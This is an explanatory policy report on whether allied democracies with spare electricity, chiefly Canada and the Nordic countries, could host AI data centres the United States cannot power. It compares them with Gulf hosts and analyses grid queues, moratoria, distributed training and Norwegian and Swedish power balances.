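# Allied democracies with spare electricity as hosts for AI computing the United States cannot house

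## The proposal to place AI computing in allied democracies

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train their models and run them for customers in data centres full of specialised chips. The largest now use as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and most of them are in the United States. Some analysts expect American developers to want more data centres than American power plants and power lines can supply in time. One proposal is to build the remainder in democratic allies of the United States with spare electricity, such as Canada, the Nordic countries, France and Australia. The obvious alternative abroad is the Gulf, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, whose governments have offered energy and money to attract American AI companies.

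*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips. *Frontier training* means training a model at or near the largest scale anyone has attempted, and *inference* means running a trained model to answer requests or do work. *Overflow compute* is AI computing that developers want but cannot power in the United States in time. The *host country* is the country where the machines are located, whoever owns them.

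### From chips to megawatts

A cluster is a group of chips wired together so they can work on the same job, and a big one may fill several buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart.

Developers usually give a cluster's size as power, the rate at which it uses electricity. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. National electricity statistics tend to use units of energy instead. A load of 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

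OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips running by December 2025, and together they drew more than 200 MW, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). That is about 2 kilowatts per chip. Based on the ratios in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the chip itself uses a little over half of this, and the processors, memory and networking around it use the rest. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 40% at peak, so 200 MW of computing needs about 240 to 280 MW of supply.

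Abilene has since grown to 824 MW but is only the third-largest site that Epoch AI knows of. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 MW. The power draw of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace held, the largest site would draw about 5 GW by mid-2028. This is a steep extrapolation, but developers have already announced campuses of that size.

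Power matters more than chips or land in deciding where a cluster goes. Chip makers charge much the same price everywhere. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of computing at $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking, so about two thirds of the bill hardly changes with the country. The supply of power varies much more. Most grids have no spare gigawatt, and adding one is slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new American power source took five years on average to connect in 2023, against less than two between 2000 and 2007, and that buyers of large transformers in North America now wait more than two years. Some developers avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, mostly from gas (*behind-the-meter power*), but turbine makers have long waiting lists too. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling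 of its electricity price would, which helps explain why a developer in Texas would consider Finland.

### Who hosts AI compute today

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, played marginal roles. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, which relies on customs records and counts where AI compute has ended up since 2022. As of late October 2026, it puts 72% in the United States and about 10% in China. The two estimates measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show that the American share fell. The newer estimate implies that all other countries, including allies and Gulf states, share a little under a fifth.

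*Compute Forecast*, by Europe 2031, a project that writes scenarios about Europe and AI, estimates Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts gave for early 2025. It projects that Europe will reach around 2 GW by the end of 2026, and it places most of today's capacity in the Nordic countries. The two largest American sites together draw slightly more than 2 GW. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI clusters in operation as of June 2026.

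The plans are much bigger. Europe 2031 adds up known and announced European sites to almost 21 GW by 2031, with the largest part in France, and lists Canadian projects of 2.4 and 1.2 GW. It acknowledges that announcements are weak evidence, since many projects never get built. Even if most of these do, Europe's share would rise only to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031, because everyone else is building too.

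All of these shares, except those counted by owner, are based on location. Ownership is even more lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting their computing in all countries. Companies like these, which run very large data centres worldwide, are called *hyperscalers*. One of them could well own a cluster in Norway or Quebec, or be its main customer, so hosting would move to an ally while ownership stayed American.

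### How the question arose

The Gulf's offers came before this proposal. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment deal with G42, the leading Emirati AI company. That September it joined the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and two American investment firms in a partnership that might put $100 billion into data centres and their infrastructure. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers both deals and the talks between Emirati leaders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

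Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made an early objection to hosting AI clusters in autocracies in his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, and thought that clusters on this path might train AI systems of decisive military importance. He warned that an autocracy hosting one could send agents to steal the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), seize the buildings and run the machines itself, or use the threat of doing so in negotiations. He therefore wanted the clusters "built in America (or close democratic allies)". His power forecast has been fairly accurate so far, as the largest site now draws a little over 1 GW. Epoch AI's ten-month doubling time would give about 7 GW by the end of 2028, which is below his figure for that year.

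By late 2024, officials in Washington shared this worry. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reported that a domestic "power crunch" was driving the Gulf deals. It cited an Institute for Progress estimate that AI data centres would need 130 GW more power by 2030, while total American generation was likely to grow by only 30 GW. The 130 GW figure is for the whole world, so the comparison overstates the American shortfall. But Tim Fist, who helped produce the estimate, thought the country could probably build only a few 5 GW data centres by 2030, even with government help. Others whom Transformer interviewed feared that China could steal models more easily from foreign sites, or could rent the chips there.

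The Trump administration backed AI computing in the Gulf anyway. In May 2025 the president signed agreements in the UAE that included a 5 GW data centre campus, and a week after the visit OpenAI announced a 1 GW project with G42, according to Latitude Media's *The Middle East is embracing AI*. The Saudi AI company Humain planned to deploy up to 500 MW each of AMD and Nvidia chips, starting in 2026. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The Carnegie paper, published three months later, makes the fullest case so far for allied hosts.

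### Four positions

In its strong form, the proposal would make allied democracies the main hosts for frontier training that the United States cannot power, leaving little of it for the Gulf. In its weak form, allies would take a share alongside the Gulf so that the United States does not depend too heavily on its own grid or on a few Gulf monarchies.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues hold the weak form. They want the United States to keep working with the Gulf states but to "take care not to over-rely on them", because the region is volatile, its governments have close ties to China, and a site in Abu Dhabi does nothing for a customer whose law requires data to stay at home. Allies, they argue, can offer four things:

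- geography, such as Canadian rivers, Nordic cold and Australian sun;
- political relief, since opposition to data centres should soften if no one country carries all of them;
- electricity, because the allies' combined generation is large;
- capital, including a Norwegian state fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

The point about electricity is currently the weakest, because a country's total generation shows little about how much it could supply to a new customer. Most of that output already has buyers.

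The strong form of the proposal is harder to attribute to anyone. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and the Carnegie paper both leave room for the Gulf, and Aschenbrenner mentions allies mainly in a parenthesis. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) pairs allied electricity with secure data centres, which points towards the strong form. The strong form still matters because Aschenbrenner's security argument leads to it if American electricity does run short. It would also require much more of the hosts. The Carnegie paper models a 100 MW data centre, which it describes as large but no longer of frontier-training scale. A country might have room for several of these but no single site for a gigawatt one. The Carnegie paper also concedes that copyright law may make frontier training difficult in some jurisdictions.

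Some reject both forms of the proposal and argue that the United States should build everything at home. Aschenbrenner, the clearest advocate of this view, calculates that the Marcellus and Utica gas fields around Pennsylvania already produce enough gas to generate almost 150 GW continuously, and that about 1,200 new wells would supply a 100 GW cluster. On this view, the obstacles are permits, utility regulation and climate commitments, all of which Americans could change. Aschenbrenner expected turbines to be harder to get than gas but judged the problem manageable. That judgement has proved too optimistic, since GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Legislators in several states, including Georgia and Oklahoma, have also proposed bills to block new data centres. However, Phillips-Robins and colleagues find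 that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, which is a point in favour of building at home.

The last position is to build the overflow mainly in the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) comes closest to it, with a plan for the Gulf monarchies to become the world's third great centre of compute after the United States and China. The plan relies on abundant energy, which the paper contrasts with Europe's constraints, and on technical alignment with American firms, which would make the region a "force multiplier" for American capacity. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Why Trump's Gulf Tour Matters for Energy, AI, and Geopolitics* adds that the UAE can site and build power plants quickly. CSET gives more conditional support, saying the Gulf partnerships could become models for later American deals if the partners build in transparency,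 security and accountability from the start.

The Gulf would find it hard to host nearly all the AI computing that the United States cannot house, because its power system is too small. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, compared with 4,300 TWh in the United States. A 5 GW campus at full load would use about 44 TWh a year, a little over a twentieth of the Gulf total. The region could plausibly power a few such campuses, but it would have to rebuild its power system to take many tens of gigawatts.

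These positions treat AI computing as a single category, though it may not be one. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) instead examines which workloads can go to which countries and on what conditions. Someone could reasonably want frontier training in the United States, inference in the Gulf and both in Canada.

### What a host has to offer

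Any candidate country, allied or not, faces four practical tests: grid capacity, speed, cost and capital. The grid must have power left after the country's own demand, at any hour and in any weather, and be able to carry it to the site. Speed is usually measured by *time to power*, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Cost covers electricity, construction and tax. Someone must also provide the capital, which comes to $190 billion for 5 GW of computing at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. The Gulf states can draw on *sovereign wealth funds*, investment funds that a state owns, while most allied hosts would depend on hyperscalers and private lenders. Control must be assessed separately, because a country that passes all four tests could still be a poor choice if its government, or a hostile one, could interfere with the cluster.

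The proposal also depends on the United States having more AI chips than it can power. Europe 2031 assumes that the supply chain is already producing AI chips at close to its maximum rate, so building more clusters in Europe would not increase the world's total compute. In its ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15% of that total by 2031, and most of the gain comes out of the American share. The Carnegie paper starts from the concern that power will run short before chips do. If that is right, allied sites would put to work chips that would otherwise have waited for electricity. But if chips are the tighter limit, those sites would mostly use chips that would otherwise have gone to American clusters.

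## Whether the United States will run short of sites, and which AI work could move

The US Department of Energy compared the main forecasts of how much extra power American data centres will need by 2030 and found a range from about 35 to 108 GW, according to the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expected 30 GW of new generation, which would leave a gap of 5 GW under the lowest forecast and 78 GW under the highest. The country could close the smaller gap by keeping open some of the 35 GW of coal plants that IFP counts as due to retire by the end of 2029, but even keeping all of them open would not close the larger one.

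The AI industry's forecasts tend to be high. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would benefit from faster power-plant construction, said in 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Ostrovsky (2026), in the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. At full capacity, they would use 876 TWh a year, about a fifth of what the country generated in 2023. S&P Global expects consumption from the grid to rise by 17%, or very roughly 730 TWh, between 2025 and 2030, an increase that includes electric heating, cars and new factories. Both forecasts can be right only if many data centres generate their own power or run well below capacity.

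A shortage, if one comes, should be worst from about 2028, because the largest additions come late in the decade. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI power capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If three-quarters of that was American, the country had some 22 GW. Growth from there to 100 GW at a constant percentage rate would add only 8 GW in 2026 but 26 GW in 2030. The buildout is roughly on this path so far, even though most announced capacity is delayed. SynMax, a company that tracks construction, estimates that about 10 GW of data centres will probably open in 2026, though developers had announced more than 30 GW.

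### Queues, turbines and moratoria

New power plants wait a long time to connect to the grid because the operator must first study how each one will change power flows, and those studies are badly backlogged. Operators mostly take projects in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind less important ones, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a wait of 55 months for connection requests above 200 MW and treats it as the wait for a large data centre. But Works in Progress gives the same figure for the median power plant in 2023, so both numbers may describe power plants. If so, there is less evidence about how long data centres wait than there appears to be.

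New power lines won't help much before 2030. IFP reports that Americans built about 4,000 miles of lines in 2013 but now build closer to 500 miles a year, and that an average line takes ten years. Equipment is backlogged too. The Carnegie paper says GE Vernova's gas turbines are sold out through 2028, while IFP says they are sold out beyond 2030. On either estimate, a developer who orders a large turbine today will get it too late for a data centre planned for 2028. Canary Media, a clean-energy news site, reports that the rush for gas has doubled the cost of gas plants and that two-thirds of proposed plants have no named turbine maker.

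Opposition to data centres has also grown quickly. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to freeze permits for 12 months (Dalban 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul has since launched the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. Some legislators think it is too weak, and in early December a bill with strict rules was on its way to her desk (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). The same week, Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups pressed for a moratorium (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

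Other state leaders have hesitated to copy New York, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction. In one week of September, eight more local governments approved moratoriums and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban, according to Strisker's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing*. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes how some governments now act before any developer has proposed a project. States are also less keen to attract developers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 473 bills on data centres for the 2026 sessions, of which 11% offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% of an earlier set of 308 bills.

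When a county imposes a moratorium, projects mostly move to another county, so the number of moratoriums overstates their effect on national supply. Moratoriums in Virginia could matter most because the state has one of the country's highest concentrations of data centres. Its lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

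### The case that developers will find the power at home

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing. But Ho, Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky answers "probably" when asked, in effect, whether supply will keep up.

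Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A data centre built around Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. IFP puts the electricity at 5% of that, about $560 a year. If a developer paid three times the usual price for power, its yearly costs would rise by about a tenth. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for the chips will probably manage to pay for the power, and that American generation stayed flat for decades because demand was flat. This is persuasive for fuel and generating equipment, where more money brings more output, but less so for grid connections, because developers can't always buy a place in the queue.

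On-site gas is the main way around the queue. A developer that generates its own electricity needs no grid study or new transmission line, and it can start with small machines while it waits for large ones. xAI, now part of SpaceX, brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. About a fifth of projects have turned to off-grid gas, according to Canary Media, often with adapted aircraft engines. These are easy to get, but they are designed for short periods of peak demand, so they are noisy and burn more fuel.

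The extra cost is modest for such a profitable business. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a 100 MW American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling turbine prices reduces that value by $168 million, and doubling gas prices reduces it by $20 million. A year's delay reduces it by more than three times as much as doubling turbine prices. Turbines can also harm people living nearby. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked near xAI's first Memphis site after the company installed turbines there. Such pollution gives residents elsewhere a reason to want a moratorium.

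Generating power from gas on site gets much harder at around a gigawatt, because a site that size needs its own large pipeline. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Developers mostly treat on-site gas as a stopgap. Crusoe plans to move the site it is building in Abilene onto the grid, and Colossus in Memphis already uses grid power except at peak hours, when it runs its own generators. Gas supply is a smaller worry nationally. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, expects AI to require 10 to 20% more American gas production and thinks this is technically feasible, though new export terminals will need about as much again. Workers could be scarcer than gas. Abilene employs more than 5,000 people for 1.2 GW, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* scales this up to 417,000 for 100 GW, compared with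 800,000 electricians in the whole country.

Spare capacity on the existing grid is another source of power, because utilities build for the busiest hours of the year and much of their equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose work Epoch AI cites, found that existing grids could supply 76 GW to new data centres if operators agreed to brief cuts. These would total 0.25% of a data centre's annual energy, equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown, and an operator could spread them over more hours by shutting down only in part. According to Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap*, the most common grade of data centre allows 1.6 hours of downtime a year, so 22 hours would far exceed its contract limit. The lowest grade allows almost 29 hours (99.671% uptime), which might be acceptable for training runs because they can save their progress and resume.

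The 76 GW happens to be close to the 78 GW gap under the highest demand forecast, but it is scattered across many regional grids, and few developers have asked for it on these terms. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* attributes this to grid planners assuming that every site draws its full load at the same moment, and to the lack of a market framework that pays large customers to cut back when power is scarce. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The rules are part of the obstacle, and regulators could change them faster than anyone could build 76 GW of power plants.

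Developers can also choose which state to build in. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives Texas, which has plentiful gas and fewer rules, as an example of where companies plan gigawatt sites. In the Carnegie model, an American project takes about 24 months from approval to its first running chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that this speed is largely limited to places like Texas and does not extend to California. The size of the American grid also helps. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, so allies could relieve a small American shortage but not one of 78 GW.

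Measured build times partly support the optimists. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had no chips running in February 2025 and now draws more than a gigawatt. However, Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or permits show that work on the land has begun. By then a developer may have spent years securing the site and its power. The sample also leaves out every project that never reached that stage. The finding is therefore good evidence of how fast Americans build, but weak evidence of how many more such sites they can find.

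IFP doubts that developers will find enough of them without federal help. It proposes "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW, with total capacity eventually reaching tens or hundreds of gigawatts. The government would choose places such as federal land, where local control is limited, or the sites of nuclear plants and retiring coal plants, which already have heavy grid equipment. It would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign states. Two or three working zones would remove much of the reason to put frontier training abroad. President Biden's order of January 2025 opened federal land to data centres, but IFP thought it did too little about permits and turbines, and objected that it allowed only clean power.

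A general shortage of sites before 2028 looks unlikely. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected American sites to hold the record for computing capacity until January 2028, and OpenAI's Stargate project alone should exceed 9 GW in the United States by 2029. Later years are much harder to predict. Developers would then need to add more than 20 GW a year, some of it in single sites of several gigawatts, and it is not clear that on-site gas power or the hours when the grid has spare capacity could support sites that large.

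### Which work has to be where

No customer waits for a training run to respond, so a developer can put it wherever there is power. But it needs a lot of power in one place, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest inside one campus. Epoch AI calculated from trends up to 2025 that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW, more than the roughly 7 GW that the largest American power plant can generate.

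Inference is easier to split among sites, because each request is separate and a 50 MW site can handle a share of them. Distance may limit where it can run. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a 7,000 km cable between Virginia and Norway adds 70 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer or an hour for a coding agent wouldn't notice, but the delay might matter in a spoken conversation. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, a panel that advises the US government, judged that operators could route some inference between regions with little effect on users. The board was considering regions under strain at peak hours, but the same reasoning extends to Quebec.

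The law also limits which work can move, because some customers must keep their data inside a particular territory. This rules out moving certain American work, such as sensitive government business. It also favours European hosts for European customers, who might need computing in Europe whatever happens to the American grid.

Research computing falls somewhere between. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at each of three developers (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai). The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models. Many experiments would fit in a site of 100 MW or less. Developers also use a growing share of their computing to generate artificial training data and to let models practise tasks, and Epoch AI notes that both split easily into independent pieces. But a company's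 experiments can reveal its newest methods, so it may be slower to send them abroad than a product already on sale.

### Splitting one training run between distant sites

If a developer can't find 10 GW in one place, it can try to link smaller sites. The simplest method is *data parallelism*. Each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of training text to calculate a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The sites then combine their gradients, apply the same corrections everywhere and start the next batch.

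Epoch AI modelled a 10 GW training run spread over 23 American sites, each next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare and linked by a 4,800 km fibre network. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in 100 days. Batches much larger than 1.1 billion tokens would bring sharply diminishing returns, so the run needs about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must finish each exchange of data in roughly a quarter of a second.

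A signal needs only 24 milliseconds of that time to cross the network. At 16 bits per parameter, one set of corrections comes to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits), which a link of 6 petabits per second carries in about 190 milliseconds. The total is roughly 220 milliseconds. The fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

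The same arithmetic gives a much longer delay for a run that crosses an ocean. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what the example requires. Sending the corrections through it would take almost six seconds, longer than the calculation itself, and could more than double the length of the run. A smaller model or less frequent exchanges would reduce the delay. As things stand, a site in Ontario could join an American run by land much more easily than a site in Norway could by undersea cable.

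Developers have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Nvidia's model had 340 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth of the size in Epoch AI's example, so the test shows that the method works but not that it works at 10 GW. Microsoft and Google are now building linked gigawatt sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and could divide a 10 GW run into ten 1 GW blocks.

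Each link between sites adds a possible point of failure, and a network across several states needs permits in all of them. A new training method that required more communication could also put the owner of scattered sites at a disadvantage. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to fill the largest single sites they can get and to split a training run only when they have to, probably above 10 GW. This weakens the argument for training in allied countries, because a developer that can link distant sites can link American ones first.

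### Moving inference to make room for training

An ally could host AI work that the United States has no room for without hosting any frontier training. Suppose a developer has a 1 GW campus in Texas and uses half its power to answer customers' requests and half to train models. It wants to train with the full gigawatt but can't get more power in Texas. If it moves the customers' requests to five new 100 MW sites in Canada and Finland, it can use the whole Texas campus for training. A 100 MW site is too small for frontier training but big enough to answer requests, and the sites don't need a fast link between them.

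Moving inference abroad helps training in the United States only if the power it frees is in the right place. A developer that had been answering requests from ten small sites in American cities would free only those sites, and would then have to link them for training. It is easier to send the next 500 MW of inference growth abroad and reserve the next large American campus for training.

It also takes more chips. The developer in the example needs around 200,000 more of Nvidia's GB200s to go from 1 GW to 1.5 GW. If it can't buy them, moving inference only leaves chips idle in Texas or racks empty in Finland. The swap may not reduce the load on the American grid either. Demand for inference rises and falls over the day, while a training run draws nearly constant power, so the Texas campus would probably use more electricity after the swap.

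The work that could move abroad is, at most, all inference except what needs a very fast response or must stay on American soil. That amount should rise as AI use grows and more of it consists of agents working for hours at a time. The machines abroad would still hold copies of the model's weights, so a developer worried about theft would have to protect five foreign sites as carefully as its campus in Texas. The hosts would need reliable electricity at all hours, because customers send requests even on still winter nights, when wind and solar farms produce little power.

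## How to tell whether a country has electricity to spare

A country can take on a cluster without new power plants only if it has *surplus power*: *firm power* (electricity available at any hour in any weather) that its own users don't need and its grid can carry to the site. Claims that a country has electricity to spare usually rest on one of four simpler measures:

- yearly net exports, meaning the energy a country generates in a year minus the energy it uses;
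- the peak margin, meaning the power its plants can supply in the hour of highest demand minus that demand;
- low wholesale prices in one part of the country;
- unused capacity at the substation where the data centre would connect.

Net exports are easy to look up, but they reveal the least about a particular site. *Kraftbalansen på den svenska elmarknaden, rapport vår 2026* (2026), a report by the Swedish grid operator Svenska kraftnät, distinguishes an energy balance, which covers a whole year or season, from a power balance, which covers a single moment. It uses "capacity shortage" for when the system has enough power but can't carry it to customers, such as a new server hall, in a particular area. In the winter of 2025/26, output from Sweden's wind farms ranged from 0.3 to 13 GW. A country can export heavily in windy weeks, import in calm ones and still end the year with a surplus, but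 a one-gigawatt cluster needs that much power in calm weeks too.

Low prices are a better clue to where the spare power is. A *price zone* is a part of a country with its own wholesale electricity price, and prices differ between zones when the lines joining them are full. Northern Norway had the lowest average price in Europe in 2025, at 10 øre per kilowatt-hour (about one US cent), while prices in the southern zones were 55 to 77 øre. The Norwegian energy regulator NVE, in *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026), attributes the low northern price to a large surplus and too few lines out of the region. A cluster in the north could use some of that surplus, but the price advantage may not last. In the northernmost Swedish zone, the average winter price rose from €17 to €61 per megawatt-hour in one year, as reservoirs fell and a new line roughly doubled the capacity for sending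 power to Finland.

Many apparently good sites fail because the local substation has too little capacity to spare. Grid operators must keep the system running if any one component breaks, so they can't use all the capacity they have. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 MW, feed a substation whose customers use 500 MW. A new customer can have only 100 MW, even though 700 MW of line capacity is unused, because each line must be able to carry everything if the other fails.

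In April 2026 the Norwegian grid operator, Statnett, stopped reserving capacity for large new industrial customers north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle. It judged that the lines into and within the region could not safely carry the capacity it had already reserved on top of ordinary growth. *Norge har kraften, men kan ikke si når den er tilgjengelig* (Hamar, 2026) puts demand there at about 1,500 MW, with another 1,150 MW reserved and 1,100 MW in the queue. The region has Europe's cheapest electricity, but a new AI cluster currently can't reserve any of it. NVE, the Norwegian energy directorate, finds room on the main grid in north-western Hallingdal, a valley in southern Norway where large power plants already connect. A customer there reduces the load on the lines by using power that would otherwise be sent elsewhere.

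### From terawatt-hours to clusters

A 1 GW cluster running at full load all year uses 8.76 TWh. At lower loads, its annual use is that figure multiplied by its load factor (its average draw as a share of the maximum). The regulator NVE assumes a load factor of 70% for data centres in *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026), which would reduce the total to 6.1 TWh. Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, estimates 6.9 TWh for a campus of up to 1 GW that the developer Nscale wants to build at Hemnes in northern Norway, implying a load factor of 79%. Full load is the safer assumption for a training cluster, because its draw is nearly constant.

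All of these figures are large for Norway. Norwegian data centres used 3.3 TWh in 2025, according to NVE, which based its figure on national meter data. A single 1 GW cluster would use 2.7 times as much in a year. *Why the Nordics are emerging as the world’s AI infrastructure superpower* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the chief executive of Viking Digital, puts the data centres' yearly use at about 2.79 TWh, which is too low for 2025.

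Norway and Sweden are useful to compare because they generate almost the same amount of electricity. The Norwegian figures below are from NVE and the Swedish ones from Svenska kraftnät. Svenska kraftnät deliberately assumed high demand in its forecast, which is from *Aktuella tendenser i kraftsystemet* (2025).

| | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, 2025 | 161 TWh | 168 TWh |
| Main sources | Hydropower (144 TWh) | Hydropower (69 TWh), nuclear (45 TWh), wind (39 TWh) |
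| Domestic use, 2025 | 138 TWh | 134 TWh |
| Net exports, 2025 | 23 TWh | about 34 TWh |
| 1 GW clusters those exports could feed | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Peak demand, winter 2025/26 | 25.3 GW | 24.8 GW |
| Balance at the peak | 2.6 GW to spare (calculated for a severe hour) | 0.2 GW of net imports (measured) |
| Demand forecast for 2030 | 157 TWh | 177 TWh |

The 57 TWh that Norway and Sweden exported between them could power six 1 GW clusters, with some left over, but their neighbours already use part of it. NVE puts the whole Nordic region's 2025 surplus at about 42 TWh, enough for fewer than five clusters. The difference implies that Finland and Denmark together used about 15 TWh more than they generated. Sweden sent Finland a net 4.9 TWh over four winter months, so a cluster in Finland would draw on some of the same power as a cluster in Sweden.

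Norway's surplus was also unusually large that year, because the country generated about 3 TWh more than normal and mild weather reduced demand by about 4 TWh. NVE puts the surplus in a normal year at about 15 TWh, enough for 1.7 clusters.

Net exports can't show whether Iceland or Australia has electricity to spare, because neither has a power cable to another country and their exports are zero however much they could generate. Their surplus has to be estimated from idle plants, wasted wind and solar power, or projects that could be built.

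Peak demand matters much more in Sweden than in Norway. NVE compares Norway's highest demand with the lowest output it expects to be available in a cold spell, and still finds 2.6 GW to spare. That is more than enough for the 1.7 clusters the country could supply over a normal year, so water limits Norway more than peak capacity does.

Sweden has 54 GW of generating capacity, more than twice its peak demand, but over 40% of that capacity is wind and solar. In its hour of highest demand, on the morning of 12 January 2026, the wind farms ran at 18% of capacity, the solar panels produced nothing and the country was a net importer. Judged by that hour, Sweden had no spare electricity for even one cluster, although it exports 34 TWh a year.

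That is a harsh way to judge Sweden. Svenska kraftnät notes that countries usually import power because it is cheaper abroad, and only rarely because their own plants can't meet demand. Sweden was a net importer for only 52 hours that winter, less than 2% of the time. A 1 GW cluster would add to those hours, since hourly net exports were presumably sometimes below 1 GW. But if the cluster could shut down or run on its own generators for a total of a few days each winter, that would solve most of the peak problem.

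A cluster that needs power in every hour is much harder to accommodate. Svenska kraftnät could have called on about 1.6 GW of extra supply in southern Sweden during the peak hour, but it needs such reserves for sudden faults. Norwegian companies had offered another 3.2 GW, but the lines could carry only 30 MW of it to southern Sweden. The two grid operators can free more capacity in an emergency. If wind output had fallen to the 9% of capacity that Svenska kraftnät assumes in its planning, Sweden would have had 1.7 GW less supply.

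### Dry years

Hydropower with reservoirs is reliable from hour to hour, because operators can release more water when demand peaks, but a dry year can still reduce the supply. At the end of 2025, the Nordic stock of water in reservoirs, snow and soil was 4 TWh below normal, according to the Swedish Energy Agency's bulletin *Sveriges energiläge* (2026). By mid-February it was 26 TWh below, enough energy to run three 1 GW clusters for a year. In the dry year of 2010 the shortfall reached 41 TWh, about as much as the region's entire surplus in 2025.

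Some of Norway's record exports in 2025 came from stored water. Its hydropower plants generated about 144 TWh from 138 TWh of usable inflow, drawing down the reservoirs by roughly 6 TWh. The following winter brought little snow. In June 2026, the Swedish agency Energimyndigheten cut its forecast of Sweden's generation for the year by 3 TWh in *Kortsiktsprognos sommar 2026 i korthet* (2026). It cited low snow, which would leave less water for the reservoirs, and long reactor overhauls.

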